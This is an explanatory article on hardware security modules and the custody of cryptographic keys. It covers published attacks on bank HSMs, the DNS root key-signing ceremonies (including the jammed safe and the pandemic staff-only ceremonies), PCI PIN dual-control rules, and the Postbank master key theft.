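A single custodian could also change their own key part by a known amount. Because the 4758 used XOR to attach a label to each key indicating its purpose, this change could make the device treat a key imported later as a different type. After seeing a draft of the research, IBM suggested checking the integrity of keys on import. Bond and Anderson replied that the last custodian could prepare a correct key for the check and an altered one for the attack. They recommended that the HSM keep a new key inside until it passed the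 check, and that each custodian have a separate permission.

An older manual procedure has been regarded as a good model. Three officials stood around a machine while someone inserted a special physical key. The machine printed three components of a new cryptographic key, each with the same check value for the complete key. The new key became active at the receiving bank only if the combined components matched that value.

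Another module, made by Prism for prepaid electricity systems, had a weakness that exposed its master key. After a user loaded each key component, the module returned a test value encrypted under the key built so far, and any user could continue adding components. In a few hours, an attacker could collect test values for 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) variants of the master key, each differing from it by a known amount, so finding any one variant would reveal the original. Finding a 56-bit key normally takes about 2<sup>55</sup> guesses, but with so many targets the attacker needed only about 2<sup>39</sup>, which a home computer of the time could make in a few days. Bond and Anderson used this attack to extract the master key from a device.

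In 2003 Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński described another attack, which used the command for checking a customer's PIN. Many banks derived the original PIN by encrypting the account number and converting the first four characters of the result to decimal digits. If the encrypted result began 22BD, for example, a standard table turned B into 1 and D into 3, giving the PIN 2213. The HSM kept the encryption key secret but let the host supply the conversion table with each request.

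A dishonest programmer could supply a table that turned every 2 into a 1 and every other digit into a 0. The HSM would then calculate the PIN as 1100. If the programmer submitted 0000 as a guess, the HSM would reject it, revealing that the real PIN contained a 2. A similar table for 7 would make the HSM accept 0000, revealing that there was no 7. Ten such queries would show that the PIN contained only 1, 2 and 3, leaving 36 possibilities. The researchers chose the tables more cleverly and cut the average number of guesses for a four-digit PIN to 15, compared with 5,000 for ordinary guessing. They estimated that an attacker could discover about 7,000 PINs in half an hour. Vendors later added settings that make an HSM accept only tables the bank has encrypted or approved in advance.

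### Taking the keys through a software flaw

The banking attacks used commands that worked as designed. In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, instead exploited programming errors to extract every key from a commercial HSM. They assumed that an attacker controlled the host computer but had no credentials for the HSM.

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how researchers attacked an HSM. They first used the manufacturer's development tools to look inside their test device, then sent it large numbers of randomly altered commands and found 14 memory errors. One of these errors let a host run its own code on the HSM without logging in. The researchers used it to alter the login check, log in as an administrator without valid credentials, copy the whole memory and retrieve the key that decrypted the secrets in it. They also bypassed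 the check on firmware signatures, which let them install a hidden program and make future keys predictable.

A quorum of smartcards would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers removed the code that enforced the login. The maker, Gemalto, identified the device as a SafeNet ProtectServer and issued fixes. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) notes that the device had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate and that a later update would not remove an existing backdoor. An operator who feared an earlier attack would have needed to update the firmware and replace the keys, and perhaps the hardware too.

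### Opening the case without leaving evidence

Flaws published in 2025 affected Entrust's nShield network HSMs, which contain an HSM card inside a larger appliance. An attacker with physical access could remove the tamper label and screws without damaging them and reach the internal parts, according to *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) describes how the attacker could then connect to a debugging port and gain greater control of the board that manages the chassis. With enough control, they could also falsify the tamper record, according to *CVE-2025-59702* from NVD, the US vulnerability database.

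Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) says that the testers did not reach the HSM card or its keys, and that Entrust knew of no attacks on customers. Entrust issued a software update. The flaws were still serious for operators who rely on seals to show whether anyone has opened a device. Requests to the HSM also pass through the appliance, so someone who controlled it might be able to interfere with them without extracting a key.

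### The DNS root operator's change of supplier

In April 2023 IANA learned that the maker of the Keyper HSM had decided to stop producing it and leave the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that the operator had chosen the Keyper partly because it was the only viable device with a Level 4 certificate. The Keyper could not export a key to another vendor's HSM. This protected the key from theft but tied it to one company's product, so moving to a new vendor meant creating a new root key.

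IANA was due to create the next root key that same month and did so on the old devices to keep its options open. It bought spare Keypers, and Kim Davies, who heads IANA's services, said it was also exploring new batteries for existing units so it could use them for at least five more years. But relying on an unsupported product for that long was risky. IANA retired the 2023 key before using it and created another, KSK-2024, on the new vendor's HSMs (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

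ICANN tested the Thales Luna and a Utimaco device and judged both suitable. It preferred the Luna for its built-in display, which makes a ceremony easier to follow, and its dedicated backup HSM. When ICANN published the plan in 2024, the Luna's FIPS 140-3 certificate was still under review. ICANN decided it could create the key before the Luna was certified, as long as certification came before the key went into use. It considered the risk low because of the vendor's reputation.

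Verisign, which holds the zone signing key, had also used the Keyper. It planned to start using a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025, according to *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025). The two organisations have separate staff and keys but again depend on the same supplier. A serious flaw in Thales's products or a decision to stop making them could affect both.

### New algorithms for old devices

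An HSM cannot stop an attacker who can calculate the private key from the public key, or who can forge signatures without the private key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (September 2026) reported a forgery method that is practical against 1,024-bit RSA keys, a length already considered obsolete.

A less certain warning concerns P-256, an elliptic curve used in many digital signatures. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) recounts that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 had been broken, but did not know the details. Schneier had earlier written that the break almost certainly did not expose working systems. The claim matters for the DNS root because ICANN has proposed creating a P-256 root key in 2027 to replace the current RSA key.

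Moving to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, will take time even where vendors already offer them. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 certificate records counted in December 2026, only 23 covered either of two main post-quantum algorithms, and just six of those were for HSMs (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). OpenSSL, a widely used software library, received a certificate for the algorithms about 19 months after releasing them. Thales launched the Luna 8 with post-quantum support in September 2026 (Singal, 2026, *Thales launches Luna 8*), little more than two years after the root operator had begun its move to the Luna 7.

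## The signing ceremony for the DNS root key

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA, operates the DNS root's key signing key (KSK). Around four times a year, it takes an HSM out of a safe, switches it on in front of witnesses and cameras, and locks it away again a few hours later. Engineers call this a key ceremony, meaning a session in which the participants follow a written script and leave a record for others to check. The first took place in June 2010, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and the 63rd on 12 November 2026.

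### Three months of signatures at a time

Wessels notes that Verisign signs the root zone every day with the zone signing key (ZSK). Opening a safe that often would be impractical. PTI uses the KSK to sign the short list of keys that resolvers should accept for the root. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) forbids any other use of the KSK except to prove possession of it. Because PTI signs the list in advance, the KSK can stay offline between ceremonies while Verisign publishes the zone without PTI's help.

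Before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file, the Key Signing Request. It contains nine bundles of public keys, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The first and last slots carry two zone signing keys (ZSKs) instead of one, because Verisign changes its ZSK each quarter and publishes the old and new keys together for a while. The ceremony produces a Signed Key Response, which contains a signature for each bundle. Verisign then publishes each bundle with its signature when its slot begins.

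Each signature lasts 21 days, about twice the length of a slot, so a short delay in publishing the next bundle would do no harm. The policy also bars signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, which limits how long someone could exploit a wrongly signed key. Anyone who stole the response would gain little, because each bundle's signature covers particular ZSKs and Verisign still holds their private keys.

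### Who controls what

PTI has one site in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and another in Culpeper, Virginia. The table shows how IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access to the key.

| Role | Number of people | What they control | Outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | At least 2 per site | One of the two keys to every deposit box | No |
| Internal Witness | At least 2 per site | Entry to the inner rooms, jointly with an administrator | No |
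| Safe Security Controller 1 | 2 per site | Combination of the safe with the HSMs | No |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | 2 per site | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | No |
| System Administrator | At least 2 per site | Codes for programming the door controls and alarms | No |
| Crypto Officer | 7 per site | The other key to one deposit box | Yes |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | 7 in total | One share of the key that protects the backups | Yes |

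Nobody may hold the combinations to both safes. A safe controller or Crypto Officer at one site may not serve at the other, but administrators and internal witnesses may serve at both.

### From the front door to the signature

Ceremony 62 took place in El Segundo on the afternoon of 12 August 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists two tasks, signing the ZSK for the last quarter of the year and destroying two old HSMs. PTI writes a new script for each ceremony from the standard procedure and posts it online. According to slides by Filip, a ceremony in May 2022 involved 14 people, lasted six hours and had a 54-page script.

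A Ceremony Administrator can pass the outer doors alone but needs an Internal Witness to enter the ceremony room. The podcast Found in the Machine describes an access card and palm scanner on the way in, then a retina scanner at the door of the room, whose walls block radio signals. The two-person rule also applies to staying in the room, so when the administrator and witness go into the inner room with the safes, a second administrator and witness stay in the ceremony room with the other participants.

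One safe controller opens the equipment safe, which holds the HSMs and the laptop that sends them commands. A different controller opens the credentials safe, where each Crypto Officer has a deposit box that opens only with both the officer's metal key and the administrator's key. The box contains the credentials for the HSM in a sealed, tamper-evident bag. The officers compare the bags' serial numbers with earlier records and check the seals for damage. An officer writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) says that past reviews led to small changes, such as a plastic shield that hides the contacts of memory cards.

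The signing laptop runs an operating system that IANA publishes along with its hash, so outsiders can inspect the software. Neither the laptop nor the hardware security module (HSM) needs a network connection. Three officers' credentials go into the HSM one at a time, and the officers must stay while it is active. Any PIN the HSM requests is 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. The PIN therefore adds no protection, and access to the HSM depends on who holds the credentials.

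The next step is to check that the request came from Verisign. PTI's staff have already calculated the file's hash and confirmed it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. At the ceremony, a Verisign representative known to the participants can read the hash aloud so that they can compare it with the one on the laptop. If someone had swapped in another key, the hashes would differ. The procedure also allows the signing program to check the request's origin automatically by tracing it back to the previous request. In either case, the program confirms that Verisign's current key was used to sign each bundle, which proves that Verisign has the private half of the key.

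The signing itself is quick. At ceremony 62, the HSM log began at 21:12 UTC, more than an hour after the scheduled start, according to the times in the file names. The first signing log dates from 22:01 and the fourth from 22:17. PTI signed four versions because it was replacing the KSK. One version was for moving the replacement to its next stage, one was for keeping it at its current stage, and two were for backing out of it. Verisign could switch versions during the quarter without waiting for another ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists a similar set of four for the ceremony in November.

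Finally, the staff switch off the HSM, export the response on portable media, and return the equipment and credentials to their safes in new sealed bags. To retire an HSM, they erase it, trigger its tamper response and verify that it has reset. The record of ceremony 62 includes a certificate of destruction for the critical components of the two old devices.

### Witnesses and the public record

The Internal Witness records every departure from the script as an exception. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* also requires an outside auditor and a Verisign representative to attend. The auditor's work leads to a SOC 3 report, an audit report written for general readers about an organisation's controls. Members of the public and the press can apply to attend, and anyone can follow the ceremony live online.

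After ceremony 62, IANA posted the original script, the annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the laptop and the HSM. Exceptions are common in these records. A Crypto Officer wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first without an exception since they took up the role two years earlier.

### Key holders from outside

Crypto Officers cannot have ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, so no single employer can give orders to everyone needed to use the key. Officers from Verisign would also weaken the separation between the KSK and the ZSK.

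No contract obliges the officers to attend. This makes them harder to pressure but less certain to be available, and PTI tries to have at least four at every ceremony in case one cannot take part. One officer cannot block a ceremony by refusing to attend, because PTI would lack a quorum only if five of the seven refused. An officer with an objection could therefore do more by stating it publicly than by staying away.

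The seven Recovery Key Share Holders rarely attend the ceremony. Each keeps a smartcard holding a share of the key that protects the backups, normally in a bank safe-deposit box near home, and proves once a year that they still have it. If both HSMs at a site failed, five of the seven holders could rebuild that key. The backups themselves stay in PTI's equipment safes.

The five-of-seven rule stayed in place after the change of HSMs, as ICANN had planned, and the 2025 policy applies it to the domain key on the new devices. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) shows that PTI replaced two holders and issued new credentials on 25 April 2024, the day before it introduced the new HSMs and generated the next KSK.

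Losing three shares would leave too few to rebuild the protecting key. PTI could still recover unless it also lost the working HSMs, which contain that key and can produce a new set of shares.

### The jammed safe

On 11 February 2020, the day before ceremony 40, workers in El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was withdrawing the old model. One lock failed and the safe would not open. Davies (2020) announced the postponement that evening in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* and said the ceremony might move to the duplicate facility in Culpeper. IANA's *Root Key Signing Ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that the fault did not endanger the safe's contents.

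A locksmith had to drill through the safe, which was the manufacturer's recommended method, according to an officer's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The job was meant to take a few hours but took two days. The officers had flown in from around the world for a two-day visit, and three could stay longer, exactly the number needed for the ceremony. They held it on the evening of 15 February and skipped some optional steps.

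Users noticed nothing because the signatures were for the quarter beginning in April. PTI's rules require a ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter starts, and this one took place nearly two weeks before that deadline. The incident also showed that someone with a drill, two days and control of the building can open a safe without the safe controller's combination, although drilling leaves a hole.

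A commenter on Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) had watched footage of an earlier ceremony in which the first safe opened only after many attempts. Nobody appeared to have reported the fault for repair. The commenter suggested that following a script so closely had stopped trained engineers from discussing an obvious problem.

### Ceremonies without the officers

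The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, by which time the pandemic had closed borders. Spreading the officers around the world had made collusion harder, and now it made a quorum almost impossible. ICANN's board minutes (2020) set out four options, from best to worst:

- **A.** Hold the ceremony as planned.
- **B.** Use only the three Culpeper officers who lived in the United States, with no spare if one fell ill.
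- **C.** Hold it in El Segundo with local staff and no officers in the room.
- **D.** Stop signing the root and ask the operators of resolvers everywhere to turn off DNSSEC checking.

Option D would have risked widespread outages because many operators would not have heard in time. If PTI had missed the ceremony, checks of the root would have begun to fail in July.

ICANN chose option C, a staff-only ceremony. Its facilities had always allowed for such ceremonies in a disaster, but the staff still needed three officers' credentials, which were in the deposit boxes. They could either drill the boxes open or ask the officers for their keys. On a mailing list for DNS operators, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the system of outside representatives. Damas, a key holder, called a staff-only ceremony the least desirable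 option but also the most likely.

Four officers agreed to send their keys to four different people near Los Angeles (Davies, 2020, *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*). The recipients were ICANN employees, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Seven people carried out the ceremony in the building while the officers and everyone else watched online and could interrupt with questions or concerns.

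PTI relaxed three rules. The officers did not have to be present while the HSM was active, employees could hold the officers' keys, and the ceremony could produce nine months of signatures instead of three. Each HSM activation still needed three credentials, and the auditor and cameras remained. ICANN's internal policy committee changed the written rules on 6 April, before the ceremony, and the board approved the plan ten days later. The board minutes, the revised rules and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, with its annotated script and recordings, are public.

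Signing so far ahead created a new risk, because if an attacker had stolen a ZSK meant for a later quarter, a signature endorsing it would already have existed. ICANN therefore kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time. It released the last of them in November 2020 (Pavez, 2020, *SKR 2021-Q1 Transmitted to Verisign*).

PTI used the same approach in February 2021, as Pavez (2020) had announced, again with seven local staff and signatures for three calendar quarters. Together, the two ceremonies covered a year and a half. Both were in El Segundo, so Culpeper had no signing ceremony from November 2019 until October 2021. Its officers had no regular opportunity to check the seals on their credentials during those 23 months.

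Myasoedov had a point about control, because on 23 April 2020 people working for a single organisation had everything they needed to use the root key. The officers could have refused to send their keys, but ICANN had already said that it might drill the boxes. They therefore gave up something closer to a guarantee of being asked than a power to prevent the ceremony. Even so, ICANN had a strong case for going ahead, because a missed ceremony would have disrupted the DNS for millions of people.

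### Do seven people hold the keys to the internet?

Headlines regularly claim that a few keyholders control the internet. Business Insider's *The Internet Is Actually Controlled By 14 People* says those people hold seven secret keys. ICANN's reply, *The Problem with "The Seven Keys"* (2017), calls such stories "completely incorrect" and points out that the keys concern only the authentication of DNS data.

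Twenty-one people from outside PTI have a role in controlling the root key. Seven are Crypto Officers at one site, seven are Crypto Officers at the other, and seven are recovery holders. The 14 officers could not sign anything on their own, because their keys open only deposit boxes inside PTI's safes and they cannot enter the building without an escort.

A handful of outsiders does not control the KSK, but ICANN slightly overstates its case when it replies that no keys cause the internet to function or not to function. Its own board concluded in 2020 that failing to use the KSK would lead to "widespread DNS resolution failure globally".

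### What the officers do not approve

The officers approve a ZSK for the next quarter, but they do not see or approve the root zone that Verisign signs with it. If someone slipped a false record for .com into the zone, Verisign would sign it along with everything else, and resolvers would accept it because the ceremony had correctly approved the ZSK. The people and systems that edit the root zone have to protect against this.

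The officers also have to trust the laptop. They can compare the hash on its screen with the one Verisign reads out, but a compromised program could display the right hash and sign something else. Publishing the software makes this harder to hide, if someone examines it and the laptop is running the published version.

PTI's staff control much of the rest, including the doors, the alarms and the script. Under the plan that Davies circulated in March 2020, a ceremony would need at least about six staff, who would get the officers' credentials by transfer or by drilling the boxes that held them. A similar number of dishonest employees in the right roles could attempt a ceremony in secret. They would have to tamper with the access logs and the cameras, and would leave drilled boxes and broken seals. The officers might not see the damage for six months, because the two sites normally take turns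 hosting ceremonies.

Both sites are also in the United States. The officer writing in APNIC worries that the government could restrict access and keep out representatives from other countries, and suggests considering another facility near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. A foreign site would help if PTI could operate it without American approval. But while PTI and most of its staff remain under American law, a court could still give orders to the people who hold the combinations.

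### Security theatre or public audit?

Some engineers have dismissed the ceremony as a show. Bush (2013) wrote in *public consultation on root zone KSK rollover*, "The more pomp, the less safe i feel." He argued that the extra complexity weakened the technical protection, and that ICANN, Verisign and the US Commerce Department were too often a political threat themselves. A ceremony run by those organisations would do little to reassure someone who already distrusted them.

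Conrad, who was ICANN's chief technology officer by 2020, replied by asking whether Bush had ever watched a signing ceremony (*public consultation on root zone KSK rollover*, 2013). He said the ceremony was elaborate so that anyone could audit how the key was managed, and contrasted this with the protection DigiNotar's customers had received. According to a post from the Internet Society, the ceremony similarly serves to make the key hard to misuse and to provide an audit.

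Holding the ceremony in front of an audience gives the operator's critics specific things to challenge: a script published in advance, a hash read aloud, a numbered bag, and a recording of what the staff did with each. The locks and quorums would work just as well in secret, but outsiders would then have only ICANN's account of what happened.

That value depends on people looking for problems. The reader who found old footage of the safe sticking had no special access, which supports Conrad's argument that anyone can audit the ceremony. But the reader raised the problem only after the lock had failed, and the officers, staff and auditor in the room apparently did not raise it at the time.

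## Dual control and split knowledge of payment keys

The DNS root has one key signing key, which PTI takes out of a safe about four times a year, whereas a large bank's HSMs use thousands of secret keys around the clock to handle customers' PINs. Most of these keys are symmetric, so two organisations that exchange encrypted PINs must both have the same secret, and neither can let any single employee learn it. Banks have traditionally used sealed envelopes and couriers to share keys under this restriction.

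### From the keypad to the issuing bank

Suppose a customer puts one bank's card into another bank's cash machine. The keypad, a small tamper-resistant device, combines the PIN with part of the account number, so that two customers with the same PIN produce different data. It then encrypts the result and sends it on. The table shows a typical route.

| Hop | Key that encrypts the PIN | Who shares the key |
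|---|---|---|
| Cash machine to the bank that runs it | PIN-encipherment key (PEK) | The machine and its bank |
| That bank to the card network | Zone PIN key (ZPK) | The bank and the network |
| Network to the bank that issued the card | A different zone PIN key | The network and the issuing bank |

At each stop, an HSM decrypts the PIN under the incoming key and re-encrypts it under the outgoing one, without showing the PIN to the host computer. The issuing bank's HSM decrypts the PIN for the last time, checks it, and tells the host only whether it was correct.

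The names of the keys come from the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021), usually called PCI PIN. The major card brands set up the Council to write security rules for their industry. PCI PIN requires a separate key for each link between two organisations and unique keys for every terminal, so a thief who extracted the keys from one cash machine could read the PINs typed there but would learn nothing about the keys in another machine.

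Many terminals calculate a new key for every transaction, starting from an initial key, using a method called DUKPT (derived unique key per transaction). The bank can recreate these keys from a single base derivation key, which must never enter a terminal. Anyone who stole the base key could work out the keys of every terminal that depends on it, so the Council requires companies to divide their terminals among several base keys, for example by region or manufacturer.

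### Keys that protect other keys

Organisations replace their working keys, such as PEKs and ZPKs, from time to time and need a safe way to deliver the new ones. A terminal master key (TMK) encrypts new PEKs sent to a terminal, and a key-encipherment key (KEK) shared by two organisations encrypts new ZPKs sent between them. Once two banks share a KEK, they can change their ZPK as often as they like over an ordinary network connection.

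The master file key (MFK), kept inside the bank's own HSMs, is above these. The bank keeps its other keys in a database, each encrypted under the MFK. To have the HSM use a key, the host sends the encrypted copy along with the data, and the HSM decrypts the key internally. A stolen copy of the database is therefore useless without the MFK, but a thief with both could decrypt every key in it.

PCI PIN requires any key that encrypts another key to be at least as strong as the key it encrypts. Triple DES, an older cipher that many payment systems still use, therefore cannot protect keys for its successor, AES. A bank moving to AES has to start at the top of the key hierarchy, with a new master file key (MFK) and new key-encrypting keys (KEKs).

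The highest key in each chain has no key above it to encrypt it. Two banks that have never shared a secret have no existing key under which to encrypt their first key-encrypting key (KEK), so people have to carry it from one bank to the other unless the banks use public-key cryptography.

### Exchanging a key by hand

For example, two banks might agree to split their first KEK into three XOR components. Each bank appoints three custodians, one for each component. No custodian may see or hold enough components, at once or over time, to rebuild the key.

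At the sending bank, at least two people enter a secure room and check the equipment for unfamiliar cables or other signs of tampering. The HSM generates the components and prints each one inside a blind mailer, a sealed envelope that hides its contents. The printer must have no network connection and no other use. The door admits people only in pairs, and an alarm sounds if anyone stays in the room alone for more than 30 seconds. Cameras watch the safes and equipment but not the keyboards, and nobody who can enter the room can access the recordings. Afterwards, the staff destroy anything that might hold a trace of a component, including the printer ribbon.

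Each custodian seals their mailer in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The sending bank tells the receiving bank the bag numbers by a separate route, because otherwise a thief could copy the component and reseal it in a new bag without anyone noticing the changed number. The three bags cannot all travel with the same courier company, even on different days, because a dishonest employee there could open all three.

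Custodians at the receiving bank check the seals and numbers, and each stores their component in a separate secure container. Neither a desk drawer nor separate envelopes in a shared safe meet this requirement. To load the key, each custodian opens their mailer and enters the component out of sight of colleagues and cameras. The device combines the components internally, so nobody sees the complete key.

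The banks then need to confirm that they have the same key. Each HSM encrypts a block of zeros under the key and displays the first few digits of the result, called a check value. Triple DES keys have check values of up to six hexadecimal digits, which gives up to 16.8 million possibilities, so a random error is very unlikely to go unnoticed. AES uses a slightly different calculation and allows up to ten digits. Each component can have its own check value, so a custodian who mistypes a component can find the mistake before the next custodian begins. A matching check value does not show whether someone copied the components in transit.

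Once the KEK works, both banks normally have to destroy its components by burning, pulping or cross-cut shredding. Someone who holds no part of the key must watch and sign an affidavit. The MFK, the bank's most powerful key, is an exception. Its components can stay in the bank's safes for years because the bank may need them again to load a replacement HSM.

The PCI Security Standards Council prohibits staff from passing on a key component by, for example, reading it aloud, leaving it on voicemail, faxing it or writing it in a manual. Assessors must test a random sample of cash machines to check that nobody has put fixed key values in them, which suggests that engineers used to do so.

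### Why half a key is not a component

PCI PIN does not allow any method that joins pieces of a key end to end. Its example is a 16-digit hexadecimal key made from two eight-digit halves. This is the 56-bit case described earlier, in which the holder of either half has only 28 bits left to guess.

The check value makes this guessing easier. A dishonest custodian could calculate it for every possible key and discard those that did not match. With a six-digit check value, only about 16 wrong keys would remain, and the custodian could usually identify the right one from a single intercepted message.

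Splitting a key into halves is weak even when the key is longer. A double-length triple DES key has 112 secret bits, but someone who knows the first half has to search for only 56 more, which specialised machines could do in the late 1990s. A custodian with one of two proper XOR components would still have to search for all 112 bits.

If a key-loading device accepts only one password, the Council allows two people to hold half of it each, provided that each half has at least five characters. Treating passwords differently from keys is reasonable if the device limits wrong attempts. Someone guessing the missing half of a key can test billions of possibilities on their own computer, while someone guessing the missing half of a password has to type each attempt into a guarded device.

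### Custodians and their managers

XOR needs every component, so one absent custodian would stop the key from being loaded. Banks therefore name a backup custodian for each component. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of being absent and a 1% chance of being corrupt, all independently. With three custodians and no backups, the bank could not load the key 27% of the time. Adding three backups reduces that to 3%, but raises the chance that corrupt people hold all three components from one in a million to about one in 127,000. The Council tells companies to appoint no more custodians than they need.

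PCI PIN also permits *m*-of-*n* shares if the company uses a recognised method such as Shamir's. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one person may hold two shares, because they would still need someone else to supply the third. This satisfies dual control, but it means two people can rebuild a key that appears to require three.

PCI PIN prohibits a group of custodians large enough to rebuild the key from reporting directly to the same person, because that manager could pressure them to hand over their components. If a key has three components, at least two of the custodians must have different managers. A manager who is also a custodian must not be able to complete the key with the help of their direct reports.

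Companies too small to arrange this may use weaker safeguards. Their custodians must still not report to one another, and they must be trained not to share components with their manager and sign an agreement not to do so. Even in a large bank, the rule covers only direct reporting lines, and these all eventually lead to the chief executive. Custodians must also be employees or contractors, unlike the Crypto Officers at the DNS root, so a bank's leaders have power over all of them.

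The company has to log every removal of a component from storage. Each entry records the time, the purpose and the bag number, and the custodian and a witness who does not hold that component both sign it. The company keeps the log for at least two years after it destroys the key. Assessors compare the numbers on the current bags with the last entries and trace the history of the most important keys back to the previous audit. If a bag number is missing from the sequence, someone may have opened the bag without recording it.

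The PCI Security Standards Council's list of events that may indicate a key compromise includes failure to document that the key has been under dual control and split knowledge since its creation. A bank that cannot account for a key's early years may therefore have to investigate the key even if nobody has noticed any fraud.

### The rules in force in 2026

The current version of PCI PIN is 3.1, from March 2021. Visa's *Updates to PCI PIN Security Requirements* made it compulsory for new assessments from 1 October that year. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard, but according to its *PIN Security* page, payment brands, banks that process merchants' payments, and others that run compliance programmes decide who has to follow it.

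PCI DSS is a separate and better-known standard that protects card numbers and other account data. Requirement 3.7.6 of version 4.0.1, which was still current in mid-2026, calls for dual control and split knowledge when people handle unencrypted keys manually. A bank that handles stored card data and PINs may have to meet both standards.

PCI PIN covers key management in far more detail than PCI DSS, with rules on couriers, printers and reporting lines. SecurityMetrics, which carries out PCI PIN assessments, says in its *PCI PIN Assessment FAQs* that a PCI PIN report can run to more than 200 pages, compared with 18 to 20 for key management under PCI DSS. Assessments take place every two years and typically cost from around $50,000.

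In September 2026 the Council published another standard, Key Management Operations (KMO) version 1.0. usd's *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026) explains that the standard focuses on how organisations run and control their keys, and leaves HSM testing to other standards. KMO initially covers keys used under PCI PIN and under the Council's standard for encrypting card data between a terminal and a payment processor. It does not replace PCI PIN, and as of 9 October companies could not yet be certified under it.

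### Tying a key to its purpose

Even when two custodians load a key correctly, they don't control how the bank's software later uses it. In older systems, little prevented someone from presenting a stored encrypted key to the HSM as a different type of key. Several attacks on bank HSMs relied on this kind of type confusion.

Older systems also often encrypted the two halves of a triple DES key separately. An attacker who could edit the database might copy the encrypted first half over the encrypted second without knowing either half. Triple DES encrypts with the first half, decrypts with the second and encrypts with the first again. If the halves are identical, the first two steps cancel out, leaving a single DES encryption with a 56-bit key.

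A key block packages an encrypted key with a label describing its permitted use, and adds a cryptographic check over the whole package. If anyone changes the label or part of the key, the check fails and the HSM rejects the block. The HSM will not use a key labelled for encrypting PINs to decrypt ordinary data, even if an authorised program sends that request.

PCI PIN introduced key blocks in three phases. Service providers had to use them for internal connections and storage from June 2019, and for connections to other organisations and networks from January 2023. The last phase, from January 2025, extended the requirement to merchants' systems, shop terminals and cash machines. Goodspeed (2021) notes in *Just Released* that the Council revised the dates because the pandemic slowed the work.

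### When nobody handles a component

Loading keys by hand becomes expensive when every terminal needs a different one. A bank that sent two custodians to each of its 10,000 cash machines would have to arrange 20,000 individual visits. Companies can load keys into terminals at a central facility before installation, but they still need a way to replace the keys later.

Remote key loading uses public-key cryptography to avoid the visits. In a typical system, each terminal leaves the factory with its own key pair and a root certificate for authenticating the bank. The bank's HSM checks the terminal's certificate, encrypts a TMK with the terminal's public key and signs the package. The terminal checks the signature and decrypts the TMK inside its secure hardware. PCI PIN requires each side to authenticate the other. It also requires the manufacturer or bank to install the root certificate directly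 in the PIN pad, because a terminal that accepted a new root over the network could accept an attacker's.

With this method, no custodian sees a component, so split knowledge no longer depends on keeping custodians apart. The risk shifts to the CA that certifies the bank and the terminals. An attacker who controlled the CA's private key could certify a false bank, send terminals a TMK that the attacker already knew, and then decrypt the PINs that customers typed. A compromised CA key may therefore affect more terminals than any two custodians could have reached. PCI PIN covers these CAs in a separate annex, which includes rules for managing their keys.

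Dual control still matters for the people who run the system. Someone can approve a new terminal, replace a certificate or make an HSM export an encrypted key without knowing any secret value. If one administrator can do these things alone, having no paper components gives little protection against that person. PCI DSS 3.7.6 would not necessarily prohibit this arrangement, because it applies to manual operations on unencrypted keys, and a fully automated system has no such operations.

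Dual control is harder to ensure with a cloud HSM because the provider owns the device and controls the building, while the bank sends commands from elsewhere. The bank may require two of its administrators to approve the import or deletion of a key, but that approval is often just a software setting. If one administrator can switch it off, that person can then import or delete keys alone. The provider's staff may also have powers over the device that the bank cannot inspect.

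These arrangements were one reason for the new KMO standard. usd writes that older, hardware-centred rules only partly fit cloud HSMs and distributed operations, and it expects auditors to ask for a clear account of how duties are divided between provider and customer.

Paper is still used, and some facilities still inject unencrypted keys into terminals inside a secure room. In November 2020 the Council postponed its requirement for encrypted injection by three years and limited it to a newer generation of terminals, according to Goodspeed.

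### The theft of Postbank's master key

Postbank's master key, whose printing led to the theft described earlier, was printed in December 2018, according to The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020), but it was apparently exposed in July, during a move between data centres. An internal security audit led the bank to suspect employees, according to Cimpanu's *South African bank to replace 12m cards after employees stole master key* (2020).

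A double-length triple DES key has 32 hexadecimal digits, so the 36-digit code in the news reports may have been the key followed by a four-digit check value.

Postbank employees used a stolen master key between March and December 2019, according to FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key*. Their 25,000 fraudulent transactions cost $3.2 million, an average of about $128 each, although other reports put the total at $3.35 million. The key also let them generate codes for customers' cards, so Postbank had to replace every card that depended on it.

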